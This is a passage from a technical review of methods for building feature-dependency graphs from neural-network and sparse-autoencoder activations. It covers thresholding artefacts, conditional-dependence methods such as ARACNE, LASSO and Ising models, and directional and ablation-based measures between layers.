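None of these graphs has any structure, yet clustering rises a hundredfold from the first row to the last.

The cut-off can also change which features are hubs. Suppose one feature scores 0.5 with 40 others, and a broader feature scores 0.1 with 2,000 others. At a cut-off of 0.3, the first has 40 edges and the second has none. At 0.05, the first still has 40, but the second has 2,000. *A Percolation-based Thresholding Method with Applications in Functional Connectivity Analysis* (2017) warns that a poorly chosen cut-off can bias measures of how central a node is.

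The threshold also affects which communities appear. Suppose month features score 0.3 with each other, as do weekday features, while a month feature scores 0.1 with a weekday feature and either kind scores 0.02 with cooking features. A threshold of 0.2 separates months from weekdays, 0.05 merges them into one community for dates, and 0.01 also connects the dates to the cooking features. All three graphs describe the same scores correctly, at different levels of detail.

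Density causes the most trouble when researchers compare two networks, such as those of two layers or two corpora. If one network has stronger dependence overall, a fixed score gives it more edges, and the extra edges alone can raise its clustering and shorten its paths. Keeping a fixed share of pairs makes the densities equal but adds less reliable edges to the weaker network. Van den Heuvel, de Lange and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *Proportional thresholding in resting-state fMRI functional connectivity networks*, using real and artificial data on patients and healthy controls. When one group had weaker correlations overall, keeping the same share of pairs usually produced differences between the groups in clustering and in efficiency, a measure based on path length.

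For example, suppose one corpus produces 3 million pairs of related features and another produces 1 million. A top-1% rule gives both networks 3 million edges, so 2 million of the second network's edges join unrelated features. If the second network's true edges alone have a clustering coefficient of 0.45, and both kinds of edge are spread evenly over the features, the whole network's coefficient is only about 0.06. It would look much less organised than the first network, even if its true edges were just as tightly clustered.

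### Small-world structure from the method

A small-world graph is far more clustered than a random graph with the same number of edges, but its paths are about as short. Neuroscientists have often reported small-world structure in the brain, along with hubs and communities. *On the use of correlation as a measure of network connectivity* (Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore, 2012) showed that part of the small-world structure comes from the measure, because networks based on correlation are inherently more clustered than random ones.

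The reason is that strong dependence tends to close triangles. If features A and C each have a phi of 0.9 with feature B, the phi between A and C must be at least 0.62. Mutual information has a similar limit:

MI(A, C) ≥ MI(A, B) + MI(B, C) − H(B)

where H(B) is the entropy of B. If A removes 80% of the uncertainty about B, and C also removes 80%, then the MI between A and C is at least 60% of B's entropy. These limits only matter for very strong relations, but weaker ones often close triangles too. A high clustering coefficient is therefore weak evidence that the model organises its features in any special way.

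Masuda and colleagues point out that correlation networks can be highly clustered even when the data are random and independent. The effect shrinks as the number of observations grows. For unrelated units whose activations follow a bell curve, a network of the top 1% of correlations has a clustering coefficient of about 0.04 with 100 observations and 0.018 with 1,000, compared with 0.01 for a random graph. With a million observations, the excess almost disappears. This source of clustering is therefore a bigger concern for brain scans than for features counted over millions of tokens.

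Thresholding can also create hubs. Cantwell, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks*, gave each pair of nodes a random score,

score(i, j) = √ρ × (Zᵢ + Zⱼ) + √(1 − 2ρ) × Yᵢⱼ

and drew an edge wherever the score exceeded a cut-off. Z is a random number for each node, which raises or lowers all of that node's scores together. Y is a separate random number for each pair. Both follow the standard bell curve, and ρ is the correlation between two scores that have a node in common.

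With 24,576 nodes, a density of 1% and ρ = 0.2, a node with an average Z has about 114 edges. The count rises to about 1,340 when Z is two standard deviations above average and falls to about four when it is two below. If ρ is zero, nearly every node has between 200 and 300 edges. Before thresholding, each node's total score follows a normal distribution, so the extreme hubs appear only when thresholding turns the scores into edges.

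In a feature network, anything that raises all of a feature's scores at once has the same effect as Z. Frequent firing raises a feature's raw MI scores in this way, so a hub in a thresholded MI network may only be a feature that fires often.

The networks in Cantwell and colleagues' model also have short paths and many more triangles than a random graph. The model can roughly reproduce the spread of edges per node in a school friendship network, a scientific co-authorship network and a protein interaction network. But it doesn't produce communities, and its clustering coefficient shrinks towards zero as the graph grows, so it can't explain communities or strong clustering in a large network. Cantwell and colleagues note that the model doesn't apply directly to correlations, because the scores it draws might not form a possible set of correlations.

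The usual test for small-world structure can also mislead. The small-world index is a graph's clustering divided by its path length, with both measured relative to the same random graph. Researchers often treat any value above 1 as a sign of a small world. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) reports the index for small image classifiers, some of which had an extra rule, based on Conway's Game of Life, that regulates each unit according to nearby inputs. With this rule, clustering was 90 to 160 times that of a random graph, which puts the index at roughly 30 to 60, but paths were also 2.6 to 2.9 times as long. Cohen and Gilmore conclude that the graph is a lattice, in which units mostly connect to others at nearby positions in the image.

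### When a single cut-off can find the true graph

A fixed cutoff can recover the true graph only if every true edge scores higher than every pair without an edge. *Identification of Nonlinear and Dependent Latent Factor Structure through Clique Search* (Kim and Zhou, 2026) calls such a graph thresholdable. In that paper, an edge means that two observed variables share a hidden cause, and the score can be any measure of pairwise dependence.

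The margin γ is half the difference between the lowest score of a true edge and the highest score of any other pair. If γ is positive and every estimated score is within γ of its true value, a cut-off halfway between those two scores recovers the graph without error.

The margin determines how much data this takes. For Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of values in two continuous variables, Kim and Zhou show that the probability of any error is at most

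(number of pairs) × 2 × exp(−nγ²/8)

with n independent observations. For 24,576 variables, keeping this below 5% takes about 18,600 observations if γ is 0.1, but 1.86 million if γ is 0.01.

The condition holds if the hidden causes are independent and the score is zero only for independent variables, which is true of MI. But hidden causes of feature activity, such as topic and style, are rarely independent. Legal text tends to be formal, for instance, so a feature for contracts and one for formal phrasing could score highly without sharing a cause.

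No amount of data helps if γ is negative. The scores in the table are true values of phi for an example with six features in two groups, where all pairs from different groups score zero.

| Pair | Phi | True edge |
|---|---|---|
| Python code, import statements | 0.70 | Yes |
| Python code, indentation | 0.60 | Yes |
| Import statements, indentation | 0.42 | No |
| Chemistry, formulas | 0.40 | Yes |
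| Chemistry, laboratory safety | 0.30 | Yes |
| Formulas, laboratory safety | 0.12 | No |

Import statements and indentation are related only because both occur in Python code, which gives them a phi of 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. Both true chemistry edges have a lower phi, so any cut-off that keeps either of them also keeps this false edge. The margin is (0.30 − 0.42) / 2 = −0.06. Keeping the top four pairs fails too, because the false edge ranks third.

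Linking each feature to its strongest neighbour happens to recover exactly the four true edges. But the rule would also give an edge to any feature unrelated to the other six.

The result can still be accurate when the condition fails. Kim and Zhou cite earlier work on linear models where the hidden structure could still be recovered with high accuracy when the condition failed by a fairly wide margin.

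### When inactive units use up the edges

Keeping a fixed share of pairs fixes the number of edges, and the wrong nodes can take them all. Cohen and Gilmore found this in their own results. They built graphs from the 100 most variable units in each layer, ranking pairs by the size of their correlation and keeping an average of six edges per unit. On two sets of handwritten characters, about 70% of the units in the ordinary classifier had no edges, which made its internal representation look more fragmented than that of the classifier with the added rule.

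The real cause was that many units had stopped responding to the images. On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, these units made up 47% of the nodes. Their activations still varied at the level of rounding errors, and these variations were correlated across units. Edges between inactive units had used up the budget, leaving active units with no edges.

Cohen and Gilmore then rebuilt the graphs from active units only, with the same average number of edges. In the ordinary classifier, the share of units without edges fell to 17% for the digits and 29% for the other set. In the classifier with the added rule, it was 22% and 25%, so the apparent difference between the classifiers almost vanished.

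SAE features that never fire drop out of the ranking because their scores are undefined, but features that fire only once or twice can distort it. Suppose the observations are documents, and 2,458 features, a tenth of the dictionary, fire only in the same garbled document. Every pair of them has a phi of 1, and their roughly 3 million pairs fill the entire top 1%, so no other feature would get an edge. Requiring a minimum number of firings before ranking the pairs prevents this.

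### Twenty neighbours per unit

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) applied the neighbour rule to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. Their nodes are coordinates of the residual stream (4,096 in Llama and OLMo) rather than neurons or features. They recorded each coordinate at the last token of 1,000 text samples and calculated the correlation between every pair. They kept each coordinate's 20 strongest correlations, whether positive or negative. A version of the Leiden algorithm that accounts for sign found between 6 and 87 communities per layer.

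The rule always produces a graph with plenty of edges to divide. Even if the coordinates were unrelated, each would still have 20 neighbours, with correlations of about 0.09 or higher. A comparison is therefore essential, and Fernando and Guitchounts had a good one in an untrained copy of OLMo with random weights.

The untrained model also had communities. To test whether they were meaningful, Fernando and Guitchounts measured how small changes to each coordinate affect the next layer's output. In all 32 layers, the communities accounted for more of this pattern than random groups of the same sizes did, and the effect was stronger than in any of the trained models. A model's architecture can therefore produce meaningful communities without training. Fernando and Guitchounts recommend that studies of activation graphs include an untrained model whenever possible.

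Another result did depend on training. Before training, small changes to coordinates with edges spread over several communities had no unusual effect on the next layer. Partway through training, these changes had a significantly larger effect than changes to other coordinates in 14 of the 32 layers, and by the end they did in 24. The count of 24 depends heavily on how the researchers find communities, since three other methods gave between 4 and 12 layers. In Gemma the difference was often reversed.

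### The case for thresholding, and the alternatives

Thresholding makes a graph small enough to store and inspect. Storing all 302 million scores takes 1.2 gigabytes at four bytes each, while a list of the top 1%, with two feature indices and a score for each edge, takes 36 megabytes. A drawing with an edge between every pair of features would also be too dense to read.

Thresholding can also make the estimates more accurate. If most pairs are unrelated, most small scores are noise, and setting them to zero removes that noise. Masuda and colleagues describe simulations in which the true covariances (correlations before scaling) were mostly zero, and several kinds of thresholding recovered them more accurately than the raw estimates did.

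Researchers can get these benefits and still keep the remaining edges' scores as weights, so that an edge of 0.35 counts for more than one of 0.20. Keeping every pair as a weighted edge avoids a cut-off, but then weak scores can add up. A feature that scores 0.001 with each of the other 24,575 has a total weight of about 25, more than a feature with 40 edges of 0.5. Geneticists often reduce this problem by raising correlations to a power. With a power of 6, a correlation of 0.9 becomes 0.53 and one of 0.3 becomes 0.0007.

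Another option is to repeat the analysis at many cut-offs. *Altered functional connectivity of the hippocampus in cortico-subcortical networks*, a study of early psychosis, cites reports that the choice of cut-off can reverse the direction of a difference between patients and controls. It therefore repeats its comparison ten times, with cut-offs from the top 1% to the top 10% of connections.

Cohen and Gilmore add edges one at a time, strongest first, and track the largest group of connected units. This group included half of the active units at about two edges per unit in the ordinary classifier, and at between four and six in the one with the added rule. At three edges per unit, only the ordinary network would look well connected, but at eight the largest group covered at least 89% of active units in both. Persistent homology extends this idea by recording the cut-offs at which groups and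 loops appear and disappear. Groups and loops that last over a wide range of cut-offs are less likely to depend on an arbitrary choice, although researchers still have to choose the range.

Finally, researchers can fit a statistical model to choose which pairs get an edge. *Thresholding functional connectomes by means of mixture modeling* (Bielczyk, Walocha and colleagues, 2018) does this for brain networks. A mixture model treats the scores as coming from different groups, such as unrelated and related pairs, and estimates which group each score probably came from. Masuda and colleagues describe block models, which estimate the communities, their number and the typical edge weights together, and can handle negative correlations.

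Kim and Zhou train a model for each candidate cut-off and choose the cut-off whose model performs best, for example on data held back from training. To build each model, they find groups of variables that are all linked to one another and treat each group as the effects of one hidden cause. This requires every hidden cause to have at least one variable that depends on no other hidden cause. The model, which can be a neural network, allows only the connections between hidden causes and the variables in their groups. Finding the groups is fast, but training a model for every candidate could take a lot of compute for a dictionary with tens of thousands of features.

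## Direct and indirect dependence

In the Python and chemistry example, no cut-off could remove the false edge between import statements and indentation without also removing true edges. The two features are dependent, but only indirectly, because the dependence disappears once we know whether the feature for Python code is active. Two features are directly, or conditionally, dependent if they remain dependent after we account for the other features.

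### A chain of three features

Suppose feature A is on in half of all observations. Feature B copies A with a 10% error rate, and feature C copies B with the same error rate. C depends on A only through B, but A and C match in 82% of observations, because both copies are correct (81%) or both are wrong (1%).

If two features are each on half the time and disagree with probability e, their MI in bits is

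MI = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

Neighbours in the chain disagree 10% of the time, which gives 0.53 bits of mutual information. A and C disagree 18% of the time, which gives about 0.32 bits. Any cut-off below 0.32 bits adds an edge between A and C, turning the chain into a triangle.

The false edge disappears if we look at the observations with B on and those with B off separately:

| Per 1,000 observations | B on | B off | All |
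|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| A on | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| C on | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| A and C both on | 405 | 5 | 410 |
| Expected if A and C were independent | 405 | 5 | 250 |

Conditional MI applies the same idea to any three features. It is the MI of A and C within each state of B, averaged according to how common each state is:

MI(A, C | B) = Σ p(b) × MI(A, C when B = b)

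For A and C this is zero. For A and B, conditioning on C still leaves 0.21 bits, so the true edge survives.

The table would look the same if B were a common cause, with A and C each copying B. Conditioning on B removes the false edge in both cases, but the two cases can't be distinguished from the counts.

### Pruning triangles with ARACNE

In the chain, the false edge is also the weakest of the three. The data-processing inequality guarantees this. If A and C interact only through B, then

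MI(A, C) ≤ the smaller of MI(A, B) and MI(B, C)

The reason is that we can split the information that B and C together carry about A in two ways:

MI(A, B) + MI(A, C | B) = MI(A, C) + MI(A, B | C)

The second term is zero in a chain and the last can't be negative, so MI(A, C) can't exceed MI(A, B). The same argument with A and C swapped shows that MI(A, C) can't exceed MI(B, C) either.

*ARACNE* (Margolin, Nemenman and colleagues) uses this inequality to prune gene networks. It first drops every pair whose MI could be due to chance. It then marks the weakest edge of each remaining triangle for removal, even if one of that triangle's edges is already marked, so the order in which it examines the triangles doesn't affect the result. ARACNE recovers the true network exactly if the MI values are exact and the network has no loops and only pairwise interactions. In the Python and chemistry example,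 it would keep the four true edges and remove the two false ones.

The method also worked on real genes. In a network built from about 340 samples of human B cells, 29 of the 56 genes directly linked to the cancer gene *c-MYC* (52%) were known or newly confirmed targets, compared with an expected 11% of random genes. The share was 19% among genes two edges away, which suggests that the pruning favours direct relations but may also cut some of them.

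ARACNE removes the weakest edge of every triangle, so it deletes a true edge whenever three features are all directly related. Because the finished network has no triangles, its clustering coefficient is zero whatever the model. This makes ARACNE a poor first step towards finding communities. If 20 features are all directly and equally related, small estimation errors decide which edge of each triangle is the weakest. When those errors are independent, only about 39 of the 190 edges survive.

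ARACNE can keep some of these edges by using a tolerance, so that it removes an edge only if it is weaker than the other two edges in its triangle by a set margin. Margolin and colleagues found that margins below 15% gave a reasonable balance between true and false edges. *Comparison of co-expression measures* recommends shrinking the margin as the number of observations grows.

The rule can also remove the wrong edge when a relation runs through two features at once. Suppose a Christmas feature and a recipe feature are independent and each on half the time, and two near-identical features for Christmas recipes fire whenever both are on. The MI is 0.81 bits between the two near-copies but only 0.31 bits between either near-copy and the Christmas feature. ARACNE keeps the edge between the near-copies and removes one of the edges to Christmas, although Christmas and recipes together fully explain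 why the near-copies fire together. The inequality holds if we treat Christmas and recipes as a single variable. Jang, Margolin and Califano (2013) extended the algorithm with higher-order tests in *hARACNe*.

### Why counting fails with thousands of features

Ideally, one would condition on every other feature in the dictionary, but this splits the data into too many groups. Conditioning on B alone divides the observations into two groups, and each further feature can double that number. With 20 features that are each on half the time, there are about a million groups, so 10 million tokens average only about ten per group. MI estimates for two common features would then be biased upward by about 0.05 nats, five times the true MI of the common pair in the earlier example.

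Conditioning on the whole dictionary causes the opposite error. In a dictionary of 24,576 features, each pair leaves 24,574 others, which have about 10^7,397 possible on/off patterns. If tokens are grouped by pattern, nearly every token is alone in its group. A single token can't show dependence, so the estimated conditional MI would be zero for almost every pair, related or not.

### One regression per feature

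Regression avoids this problem by assuming a simple form for the dependence. In the method of *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, often called nodewise LASSO, one predicts each variable from all the others. For feature j, the method chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σ (xⱼ − Σ βₖxₖ)² + λ Σ |βₖ|

where the outer sum in the first term runs over observations and the other sums run over the other features. The penalty λ sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and the features with nonzero coefficients become the neighbours of j. In the chain, C alone would predict A fairly well. But when B is also in the regression, C gets a coefficient of zero even without a penalty.

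If the variables are jointly Gaussian, a zero coefficient in the regression without a penalty means two variables are conditionally independent given the others. The method then finds the right graph as observations accumulate, even with far more variables than observations, provided each variable has few neighbours. SAE activations are never negative and usually zero, so they aren't Gaussian and this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

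An early trial applied nodewise LASSO to about 131,000 features at layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, using web text and 200 activation samples per feature. It had four steps:

1. For each feature, keep only the most strongly correlated others as candidates.
2. Run the regression on those candidates, and keep an edge only if each feature selects the other.
3. Repeat this on 30 random samples of text, each with a shuffled copy for comparison.
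4. Count how many samples each edge appears in.

| Samples in which an edge appears | Edges found | Expected by chance | Estimated share due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 | Under 0.01% |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 | 0 |

These figures imply that chance produced roughly half of the edges in a typical single sample. Requiring an edge to appear in at least two samples removed nearly all the chance edges. This left 57,047 edges, less than one per feature on average, whereas a top-1% rule would have kept about 86 million. The 302 most stable edges connect 227 features in small groups. Several of these groups concern grammar, such as possessive pronouns or forms of "to be", and most of the smallest seem to be sets of near-duplicates.

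The shuffled copies show only how many edges unrelated features would produce, so the 3.5% does not estimate how many edges are indirect. An indirect relation that the regression failed to remove would recur across samples just as a direct one would. The screening step also excludes any pair of features that becomes dependent only after accounting for other features.

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, uses a similar method but screens pairs of features by where they are active. It covers SAEs for Gemma models on web text and on a biology dataset. The graphs were sparse, stable under resampling and modular, and many neighbouring features had related meanings. Only part of the structure appeared in both datasets. Neither the similarity of the features' directions nor their raw correlations explained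 the graphs well, so the regression adds information to a correlation network, although this alone doesn't show that the information is correct.

Near-copies are a particular problem for this approach. Suppose A has a correlation of 0.5 with B, and the dictionary also contains a near-copy of B that has a correlation of 0.5 with A and 0.98 with B. The partial correlation between A and B, controlling for the copy, is only 0.06. LASSO may then keep only one of the edges from A to B and its copy, or split a weak relation between them. Pairwise MI avoids this problem because the MI of A and B doesn't depend on what else the dictionary contains.

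### The Ising model

The Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, does for on/off variables what linear regression does for bell curves. Bhalla and colleagues apply it to SAE features in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* Each feature i has a state sᵢ, which is +1 when the feature is active and −1 when it is not. The probability of a complete pattern of states is

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

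where the first sum runs over pairs and the second over single features. The h values mainly account for how often each feature fires. J is the coupling between two features, positive if they tend to fire together when all the others stay fixed and negative if they tend to exclude each other. If every pattern has some chance of occurring, J is zero exactly when the two features are conditionally independent given all the rest. In the chain, J is ½ ln 9, or about 1.10, for neighbours and zero for A and C.

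To turn the formula into actual probabilities, one would have to add up every possible pattern. Bhalla and colleagues avoid this by maximising the pseudo-likelihood, which needs only the probability of each feature's state given the others:

P(sᵢ = +1 | the others) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(hᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsⱼ)))

This is a logistic regression, the standard way of predicting a yes/no outcome. They add a penalty against unnecessary couplings, then look for communities using the size of each coupling but not its sign. *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression* (2010) studies a version with a separate LASSO-type regression for each node. The amount of data this version needs depends on the number of nodes, the largest number of neighbours any node has, and the strength of the weakest coupling in the graph.

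The condition that every pattern must be possible fails for SAEs that keep exactly k features active on each token. For any pair of features, if k − 1 of the others are active, exactly one of the pair must be, so every pair is conditionally dependent by construction. The effect on each fitted coupling is probably small when it is spread across thousands of features. It is also weaker in the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues used for their search in a real model, because those fix the number of active features per batch of tokens instead of per token.

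### Features that tile one concept

Negative couplings matter because a group of features can represent a single concept without firing together. Many concepts vary continuously, and a model's activations for them lie along a curve or surface, called a manifold. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, the days of the week form a circle. An SAE can represent a manifold by giving each feature its own small region. Features for freezing and hot temperatures belong to the same concept but seldom fire together, because a sentence about today's weather usually mentions one temperature.

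A network of positive associations would separate these mutually exclusive features, and their MI is close to zero when they are rare. The Ising model can give them a strong negative coupling.

An SAE can instead use a few features that span the whole shape and fire together, which gives positive couplings. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B mostly fell between these two cases, with overlapping groups of features for each region and couplings of both signs. They call this dilution and consider it the hardest case to recover.

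One test of the Ising model used artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Each data point combined four of the shapes in a 128-dimensional space, and the SAEs had 512 features. When about 8 to 16 features were active at a time, the couplings formed clear blocks that matched the true shapes. The blocks were weak when fewer features were active and broke into fragments when many more were active.

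The comparison on Llama was much smaller, with three features each for colours, days and temperature. Of the five measures compared, which did not include MI, Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (the probability that one feature fires given that another does) separated the three groups most clearly. The similarity of the features' directions and the correlation of their activations separated them less clearly. But conditional co-activation is a pairwise score that does not remove indirect dependence, so the comparison does not show whether removing it helped.

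Bhalla and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on an SAE with 32,768 features. They recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found one they had not looked for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

Exclusion is much harder to detect in a dictionary of that size than in the artificial one. With 64 of 32,768 features active at a time, two unrelated features of average frequency are active together only about four times per million observations, compared with about 244 times when 8 of 512 are active.

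### Sparse connections between layers

These regressions work best if each unit has few direct neighbours. For neurons in different layers, researchers can check this against the model's weights.

Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, use the fact that a neuron's input, before the nonlinear function, is a sum of contributions from earlier neurons, attention outputs and the token itself. They score each earlier unit by

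relevance = (alignment)² × (variance of the unit's activation)

where alignment is the inner product of the vector that the earlier unit adds to the residual stream and the weights with which the later neuron reads it. Two neurons that fire together only because of a shared topic get a low score if their weights don't align.

Knittel and Pfister kept each neuron's highest-scoring inputs and replaced the rest with their averages, in four GPT-2 models and a small Qwen model. Keeping the top 5% of inputs was enough to distinguish active from inactive neurons with an AUROC (the chance that an active neuron ranks above an inactive one) of over 0.9 in most layers. Keeping a random 25% gave an AUROC of only about 0.7 to 0.86 in the middle layers. The models' overall predictions changed little when every neuron used a moderately reduced set of inputs at the same time.

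Even a sparse 5% is about 2,100 inputs per neuron in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, although only a fraction of them are active on any one token. Knittel and Pfister call their percentages upper bounds because they show that the selected inputs are enough, but not that all of them are necessary. The score rates each input separately, so it doesn't account for correlations between inputs that can make their contributions reinforce or cancel each other.

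Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, tested LASSO on 17 cases with known circuits, mostly small synthetic transformers. Their method, CircuitLasso, predicts units in later layers from units in earlier ones. It got an average of 3.16 edges wrong per case, and 81% of its errors were missed edges. The best competing method, which estimates the effect of changing each unit, got 2.98 wrong and took three times as long. These results are the best evidence that regression can recover real connections, but the circuits are far smaller than a network of SAE features.

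### What these methods assume

LASSO assumes that dependence is linear. Suppose A and C both fire whenever B is active, regardless of how strong B is. B fully explains why they coincide, but a linear regression that predicts A from the strength of B and from C will give all the weight to C. LASSO will therefore miss the true edge between A and B and keep a false one between A and C. Recording each feature as on or off solves this particular problem. In tests by Yin and colleagues, a nonlinear version of CircuitLasso reduced the average number of errors only from 3.16 to 2.84 and took 3.7 times as long.

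ARACNE and the Ising model don't require relationships between features to be linear, but they assume that features depend on each other only in pairs. The Ising formula has no term for a feature's effect on how two others relate, so the model approximates that effect with pairwise couplings.

All these statistical methods also assume that the graph includes every common cause. Suppose three features each copy a hidden topic with a 10% error rate. Every pair has an MI of 0.32 bits, as A and C do in the chain, but now all three edges are indirect. ARACNE removes only one of them. Conditioning on the third feature reduces the MI of the other two only to 0.09 bits, because the third feature copies the topic with errors. Including more features that track the topic would reduce it further, which is a good reason to condition on a large dictionary.

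Yin and colleagues found a likely example in GPT-2. CircuitLasso linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a later one for words ending in "-self". They think this is probably because the two often occur in the same sentences.

The assumption can't hold in a network of features from a single layer. The model computes each layer's activations from earlier layers, so when it reads a fixed text, no feature acts on another in the same layer. Every dependence between these features comes from the text, from earlier layers or from how the SAE divides up the activations. A conditional edge in such a network can at most show that the other features in the dictionary don't fully account for the shared cause.

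## Direction and causal influence

An edge weighted by mutual information has no arrow, because MI is symmetric. Phi, Jaccard similarity and the couplings of an Ising model are symmetric too. People who read these maps often want an arrow anyway, but "from A to B" can mean three different things:

- Logical direction: B fires only when A does.
- Order of computation: the model computes A before B, because A is in an earlier layer or on an earlier token.
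- Causal direction: changing A changes B.

### What conditional firing rates show

Suppose feature A responds to the Baltic countries and feature B only to Estonia.

| Per million tokens | B on | B off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on | 990 | 9,010 | 10,000 |
| A off | 10 | 989,990 | 990,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Feature A fires 99% of the time that feature B does, but B fires only 9.9% of the time that A does, so the near-implication runs only from B to A. Mutual information can't show this direction because it is symmetric, and here it is 0.0046 nats either way.

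The difference comes entirely from how often each feature fires. Both percentages count the same 990 tokens, so their ratio always equals the ratio of the two firing rates, which is ten here. The higher percentage always runs from the rarer feature to the more common one. Schreiber makes a similar point in *Measuring Information Transfer* about conditional entropy, the uncertainty left about one variable once we know another. It differs between the two directions only because the variables have different entropies, not because information flows between them.

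At least three causal accounts fit the table. If B is in the earlier layer, the model may recognise Estonia first and use that to activate its feature for the region. If A is in the earlier layer, the model may recognise the region first and then narrow it down. Or both features may respond directly to the word "Estonia", in which case switching off either one would leave the other unchanged. Because a later layer can't affect an earlier one in the same pass through the model, knowing the layers rules out one of the first two accounts, but not the third.

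### A graph from layer to layer

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues built an early graph of this kind in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*. They used SAEs for 12 layers of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features each, and scored every pair of features in neighbouring layers. The graph has about 295,000 nodes, and they scored about 6.6 billion pairs. The order of the layers determines the direction of the arrows, whichever measure is used to score the pairs.

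They ran the model on 10 million tokens from The Pile and counted a feature as active when it reached at least 20% of its own maximum. They then reported four measures. Two were symmetric, the Pearson correlation of activation strengths and Jaccard similarity. The other two were conditional firing rates:

- Necessity is how often the earlier feature fired when the later one did.
- Sufficiency is how often the later feature fired when the earlier one did.

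If the Baltic feature were in the earlier layer, the pair in the table would have a necessity of 0.99 and a sufficiency of 0.099. The team also wrote code for MI, but the paper gives no results for it. Most pairs rarely fired together even in 10 million tokens, so their scores are based on little data.

Balcells and colleagues looked for features that pass unchanged from one layer to the next by selecting pairs with a Pearson correlation of at least 0.95. They chose this cut-off by hand, starting at 0.5. An experimenter read automatic descriptions of random pairs with scores near the cut-off, judged whether the two features meant the same thing, and moved the cut-off up or down accordingly. The descriptions were not always reliable. For example, one feature described as "padding or cushioning" fired on the words "pad" and "pads".

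One chain of features for panic ran from layer 0 to layer 5, with a correlation of 0.96 to 0.99 at each step. But more than half of all features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and this share rose to 80% in the later layers. These shares depend on the correlation cut-off for matching features, since a feature whose best match has a correlation of 0.9 counts as having disappeared.

A feature could also seem to disappear because the next layer's SAE failed to learn it. To check, Balcells and colleagues searched the part of the next layer's activations that its SAE could not reconstruct. They found no sign of the missing features there, and suggest that they may have split or merged.

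### AND and OR patterns

Necessity and sufficiency can also suggest how features combine. If a later feature has a necessity of 0.99 with each of two earlier ones, both earlier features were active at least 98% of the times it fired. Balcells and colleagues treat this as an approximate AND. In one example, a layer-2 feature for Estonia had a necessity of at least 0.999 with two layer-1 features, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Similarly, a feature for lamb followed one for sheep and one for the word "Lamb".

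High sufficiency suggests an OR relation, in which any one of several earlier features is enough to activate a later one. For example, when either of two layer-1 features for current events or states fired, a layer-2 feature for "currently" almost always fired too. The team compared examples by eye and found clearer patterns with necessity and sufficiency than with Pearson and Jaccard.

These patterns are weaker than real logic gates. High necessity means that the later feature fires only when both earlier ones do, but an AND gate must also fire every time they do. If the two earlier features fire together on 1,000 tokens, and the later one fires on 100 of those and on no others, both necessities are 1, yet the later feature stays off on 90% of the tokens where an AND gate would fire. In the OR pattern, the later feature may fire even when neither earlier one does, which a real OR gate never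 does. Small errors also add up. If ten earlier features each have a necessity of 0.99, all ten are guaranteed to be active in at least 90% of the cases where the later feature fires, rather than 99%.

### Switching off the earlier feature

Balcells and colleagues tested whether their scores tracked causal influence by ablating features. For each measure, they divided the scores into ten ranges and drew ten random pairs per range for each pair of layers, which makes about 1,100 ablations per measure. Each one went as follows:

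1. Run the model normally and record the later feature's activation. Also record the part of the earlier layer's activations that its SAE could not reconstruct.
2. Run the same text again, set the earlier feature to zero and rebuild the layer's activations from the remaining features.
3. Add back the unreconstructed part, so that the SAE's own errors don't affect the result.
4. Measure the average change in the later feature, ignoring its sign.

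The average effect rose with the score for all four measures, least clearly for Jaccard. But the relation was weak, and the paper recommends treating the graph as primarily correlational. The test ignores sign, so it also doesn't show whether the earlier feature activated or suppressed the later one.

Ablating features one at a time can miss real effects when features are redundant. If either of two earlier features is enough to activate a later one, the later feature stays active when only one of them is ablated. Each then appears to have no influence, although ablating both would switch the later feature off. This is probably common, because SAEs often learn several features for nearly the same thing, and it is one reason to intervene on whole groups of units.

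A large effect can also mislead. Each layer adds to the residual stream and leaves most of it in place, so the panic features in two neighbouring layers may mostly measure the same direction. Removing that direction lowers the second feature's activation even if the layer between them computes nothing about panic. Some of the relation between score and effect may therefore reflect copying. A pair of features with different directions would better test whether the model computes one from the other.

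### Hierarchies from conditional firing rates

Other researchers use conditional firing rates to build graphs that arrange features from general to specific. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, built such graphs for six types of SAE, using images instead of text. The SAEs had about 6,144 features each and were trained on activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4, three models that process images.

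For most of these SAEs, an arrow runs from a general "parent" to a specific "child" if

(sum of the child's activations on images where the parent is also active) / (sum of all the child's activations)

is at least 0.9. This is a conditional firing rate in which strong activations count for more. Suppose a child fires at strength 10 on 50 images with the parent active, and at strength 1 on 50 images without it. The ordinary rate is 50%, but the weighted rate is 500/550, or 91%, so the pair gets an arrow.

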